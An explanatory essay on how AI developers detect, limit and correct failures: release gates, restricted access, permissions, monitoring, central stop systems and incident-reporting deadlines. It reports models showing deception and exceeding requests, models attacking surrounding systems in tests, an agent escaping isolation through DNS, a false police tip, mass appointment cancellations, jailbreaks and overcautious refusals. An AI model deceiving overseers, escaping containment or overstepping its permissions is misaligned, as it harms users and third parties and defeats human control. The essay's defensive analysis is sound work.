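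Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw that open models will be able to find six months later. If the report waits two months for review, the maintainer takes three months to write a patch, and organisations take Moody's median of 87 days to install it, about half of them will still be exposed nearly two months after the open models catch up. If review took a week and the patch a month, half would have the patch installed about two months before the open models catch up. A six-month lead can therefore be enough or far too little, depending on how long reports wait for review and a patch, though it doesn't help against an attacker who jailbreaks a closed model.

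Faster engineering removes a larger share of the delay in fixing a hosted AI model than in fixing most software, because users don't have to install the fix. If the developer also recognises failures quickly and gives someone the authority to act, better AI can favour the defender even if there are always new jailbreaks to find. Faster repair helps much less with open-weight models that have dangerous abilities, since many copies will never get the fix.

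When the model itself causes the harm, a more capable agent can do more damage before people respond. Better AI monitors can help people notice sooner, as long as the monitors can still interpret what the agent is doing. But staff who take an hour to judge an alert will have to judge it faster to keep the damage from growing.

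## Ways to depend less on fast correction

A developer can respond faster, but it can also depend less on speed. Suppose that each year 12 flaws in the clinic booking program attract attackers, who need five days on average to exploit a flaw, while a repair takes one day. Attackers exploit one flaw in six before it is repaired, so the clinics suffer two thefts a year. Halving the firm's repair time would reduce that to about 1.1, and shipping half as many flaws would reduce it to one.

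If attackers need only an hour, they beat the repair 96% of the time, and thefts rise to about 11.5 a year. Halving the repair time now only reduces thefts to about 11.1. Shipping half as many flaws still halves the thefts, and keeping half as much patient data in the program still halves the data each theft exposes. As attackers get faster, measures like these become more valuable relative to quick repair.

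### Fewer flaws at release

A release gate is a set of conditions that a model must meet before its developer makes it available. OpenAI had a written release gate well before 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with High capability in a dangerous field until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the next level, Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

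In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's alignment. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

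The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done much better. On 1 September OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model to date. One OpenAI test gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A successor planned for October still fell short, so a developer can't assume that a new version will keep the good behaviour of the old one.

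This decision denied customers a model that people had expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). But that ability would also have let a deceptive model do more damage, and the loss was brief, since GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November.

A release gate can let an unsafe model through if its tests are weak, or if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well only then. OpenAI's leaders can also reject recommendations from the internal group that advises on safeguards, so the final decision rests with people who are accountable for product delays. They do sometimes accept a delay, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

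A safety check at public release also comes too late for a model that does harm in the laboratory, and OpenAI has added earlier checks. It made GPT-6 Astra pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. The company's November statement on frontier risk divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, and it relies more on alignment as more people get access.

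OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would also require a check during training, with structured safety documentation needed before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

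These changes are expensive. In August OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research systems, and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that monitored models use to produce their output. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this by likening it to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster. If the monitored models need 1,000 chips, monitoring needs about 200 more, however large the rest of the cluster is.

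### Fewer people who can reach the flaw

Restricting access to a model limits how many people can try to jailbreak it. Before Fable 5 came out, only about 200 organisations in Project Glasswing could use Claude Mythos, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. When Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyone, it kept Mythos 5 for Glasswing's partners. OpenAI likewise planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A developer that has vetted its users also knows whose access to cut off if something goes wrong.

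Fable 5 shows how much wide access adds to the risk. Before the launch, people in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts to get past its safeguards, over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. AISI found a jailbreak for single requests within a few hours and one for multi-step tasks after about two days, though it didn't complete a long attack. Amazon's researchers then found their technique within days of the release. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks called such safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the ability is still in the model for anyone who gets past them.

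This protection has a drawback for people outside the programme. Security researchers complained that Fable 5 refused harmless requests, such as reading a blog post or writing secure code. Partners with access to Mythos 5 can avoid that problem. A school with one overworked administrator is unlikely to become a partner, even though educational organisations ran nearly half of the servers that the PaperCut attacker took over.

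Restricted access also helps only for a limited time. Shortly before the release, Anthropic predicted that other companies could offer comparable models with fewer protections within six to 12 months. A criminal might get access sooner if a partner's login details leak.

### Less damage from each failure

The clinic's booking agent cancelled 336 appointments in a week because nothing limited it. If the clinic had let it cancel only five a day without a receptionist's approval, it would have cancelled about 35, even if nobody had noticed the problem any sooner. The drawback is that when a doctor falls ill, somebody has to approve 30 cancellations by hand.

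Permissions protect best when they list what an agent may do and block everything else. Claude Haiku 4.5 could submit its false police tip because Anthropic had listed only what was forbidden. A rule that allowed only reading web pages would have stopped it. Anthropic later applied the same idea more crudely by suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations. This prevents that kind of harm to outside websites without anyone having to predict it, but only while the isolation holds, and it makes the tests less realistic.

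OpenAI now trains its frontier models behind three barriers. Sandboxes restrict what each model can access, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a further boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways past these barriers.

An agent got out of isolation anyway on 20 September. It exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added two independent blocks. The isolation failed about a month after OpenAI announced plans already under way to strengthen it, but the failure was limited and another safeguard detected it, which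 is what OpenAI hopes to gain from having several layers.

Tight permissions are harder to keep once a model is used for real work. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model for their ordinary jobs, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. The clinic's cap works because most days bring few cancellations, but a programming agent has to be able to change code to repair it, and may need broad permissions all day.

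### Stopping the model before investigating

A person at OpenAI began looking into the DNS escape three minutes after the monitor detected it. Stopping the agent still took 2.5 hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that produce the output, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The models also stop if Control Room itself breaks down. The delay occurs because stored permission checks take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

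This removes most of the switching time but not the time people spend deciding. OpenAI has removed the decision too in one clear-cut case. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically while security staff get a call. Even 35 seconds can be too long once an attacker's agents have finished preparing. The PaperCut attacker's agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

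OpenAI also planned automatic stopping for the public version of Astra, and warned users that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but in an application built on the API, the task stops. False alarms may interrupt agents that run for a long time or do work with no obvious connection to hacking.

A broad block is easier to accept when a fallback has been prepared in advance. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Opus 4.8 handles it instead, so users often get a weaker answer rather than none. This lets Anthropic block more requests with less disruption to users while it works out which ones are dangerous.

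Quick detection helps little if nobody is on duty to respond. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which helps people report software flaws. According to Symantec's analysis, reported by Coker (2026) in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, detection took 19 minutes, but 19 hours passed before the response began, and containment took another nine. If the response had started within half an hour of detection and proceeded at the same speed, the attack would have been contained in about ten hours instead of 28. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme for newly discovered jailbreaks, and Anthropic is setting up a similar one, but neither helps with jailbreaks that nobody reports.

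### When the patch comes too late

Some security practitioners now plan for patches to arrive after the attack. Dick O'Brien, an analyst at Symantec, told a conference in Dublin in November that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". He cited the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation at a week in 2025 and a day in 2026, and projects one minute for 2027.

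That projection deserves little trust, because a few extreme cases can greatly change such an average. O'Brien's own example also shows how much the result depends on whether exploitation means an attempt or a success. Coker reports him saying that attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell 19 minutes after publication, but took more than six days to succeed against one of GreyNoise's decoys. His advice is sound even if the projection is wrong, because an organisation that needs 87 days to install a patch is already too slow.

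O'Brien wants organisations to measure their mean time to mitigate instead of their mean time to patch. To mitigate a flaw is to limit what an attacker can do with it while it is still there. The clinic's administrator could have blocked connections from outside the building until the patch was ready, at the cost of online booking. O'Brien also recommends measures that organisations can take before they know of any particular flaw:

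- Block suspicious behaviour.
- Let only approved software run.
- Give every agent and access token the fewest permissions it needs.
- Inspect data before it leaves a device.
- Tie every action by an agent to a named person.

Nearly all of this also applies to misaligned agents. AISI caught its agents through their unusual data transfers. OpenAI by default requires staff who use Codex to run Auto-Review, which hands actions it judges risky back to the user. Having a named person to call at any hour would help responders when they can't tell an attack from an authorised test.

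Fewer of these methods help against a jailbreak that produces dangerous information. The answer itself is harmful, so the developer has to use a classifier to catch it before the user sees it. When a chatbot gives a wrong dose in ordinary use, there may be no suspicious behaviour to block. Having a pharmacist check the dose is a better protection, and this works even for errors the developer hasn't discovered.

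O'Brien's measure, time to mitigate, is useful to AI developers too. For the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the change to the system prompt mitigated the problem more than a day before it was fixed. Time to mitigate better indicates how long users were exposed to the worst of the behaviour than time to fix does.

Assuming that flaws will be exploited is sensible when the developer can contain the damage. If one successful attack would be ruinous, that assumption means accepting the disaster, so the developer has to prevent the failure or withhold the capability.

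### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can also make the rest of the world harder to damage. During one test of exploit writing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the fixes, no attacker can use those flaws, including attackers with open-weight models, whom restrictions on a single company's model can't stop.

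The benefit depends on someone making the repairs. Open-source maintainers are already far behind with the flaws Anthropic has reported, so giving them better search tools would mainly add to the backlog. In its October policy paper, OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance among the weaknesses that governments should address. It also wants governments to require developers, the companies that host models, and their users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI sells the kind of AI it wants defenders to adopt, which is a reason to check its estimates of the benefit but doesn't make the proposal wrong.

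A head start helps less where defence is slow. OpenAI also has a vetted programme for the life sciences, called Rosalind, but a laboratory can't develop and distribute a vaccine as fast as a software company can send out a patch.

### What reporting deadlines can do

Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but not for fixing them. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. Both periods start only once the developer knows about the incident, so they exclude the time it takes to detect it, and a developer can meet either deadline without fixing the flaw.

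OpenAI has also set voluntary targets for telling the public about safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a case within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, will take longer. The table compares these targets with some of the times measured in 2025 and 2026.

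| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Grok on X, from the faulty update to the switch-off | 16 hours |
| PaperCut attacker's main campaign | 31 hours |
| Agents' break-in at Hugging Face | 2 days |
| **New York's reporting deadline** | **3 days** |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, from full rollout to the end of the rollback | 4 days |
| **OpenAI's target for cases that are ready** | **8 to 10 days, counting weekends** |
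| **California's reporting deadline** | **15 days** |
| **OpenAI's target after a minor investigation** | **16 to 18 days, counting weekends** |
| Medicare portal, from OpenAI documenting the breach to telling the agency | at least 29 days |

The attacks in the first three rows ended before even New York's reporting deadline would have passed. These events may not all count as critical incidents under either law, but they show that a reporting duty can do little for the people an incident harms first.

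Reporting an incident can help others more than the company that reports it. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own, previously undetected break-ins. A confidential report to a state office would have this effect only if the office passed the warning on.

A reporting deadline also forces somebody to decide how serious an incident is. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the agents' behaviour in May and June, but nobody connected them. If a serious incident has to be reported within three days, a manager has a reason to ask what each alert means. The reports could also eventually provide data on repair times, which AI developers seldom publish, if they include those times and the state releases them.

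The duty to report could also discourage developers from looking for incidents if the deadline runs from when they learn of one. One of the incidents OpenAI published in September dated from the previous October. Such a rule would not penalise a delay like this if the developer had discovered the incident late, so lawmakers would also need to require monitoring.

### What caution costs

All of these measures also hurt legitimate users. Shelving a model deprives them of its benefits, a strict classifier blocks administrators trying to secure a server, and an automatic pause can ruin a long job. Developers should reserve the most disruptive measures for the most severe harms. Delaying a release by some weeks is reasonable to avoid deploying a deceptive agent with broad permissions, but would be excessive to fix a chatbot that asks too many questions.

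Caution can also leave developers knowing less about how their models fail. OpenAI concluded that its experience with the long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because limited internal use had exposed failures that its tests missed. Staged access keeps part of this benefit, since a few hundred partners doing real work will find problems that tests miss. But vetted partners are unlikely to behave like criminals, and they are too few to reveal rare failures reliably. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a group that holds 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A developer that widens access in steps will therefore still discover some failures only at the last step, when it most needs to be able to stop the model quickly.

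Holding back a public release could also widen the gap between what a company uses internally and what outsiders can study. Gates before internal use reduce that gap because they also slow the company's own work.

The hardest objection is that a rival could release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The more cautious company would then lose customers, and attackers would be delayed only slightly. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

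So far, pausing has set OpenAI back less than this suggests. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra in September. A pause of many months would set it back more. OpenAI wants developers to agree on common standards "with or without government support", and it wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. No company can be sure that the others will keep to such an agreement unless someone can check.

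How much a company achieves by acting alone depends on the kind of failure. If several models can supply the same weapon recipe, one careful developer makes little difference. But a misaligned agent is dangerous wherever it runs, so a developer that isolates its own agents removes a source of harm even if its competitors do nothing.
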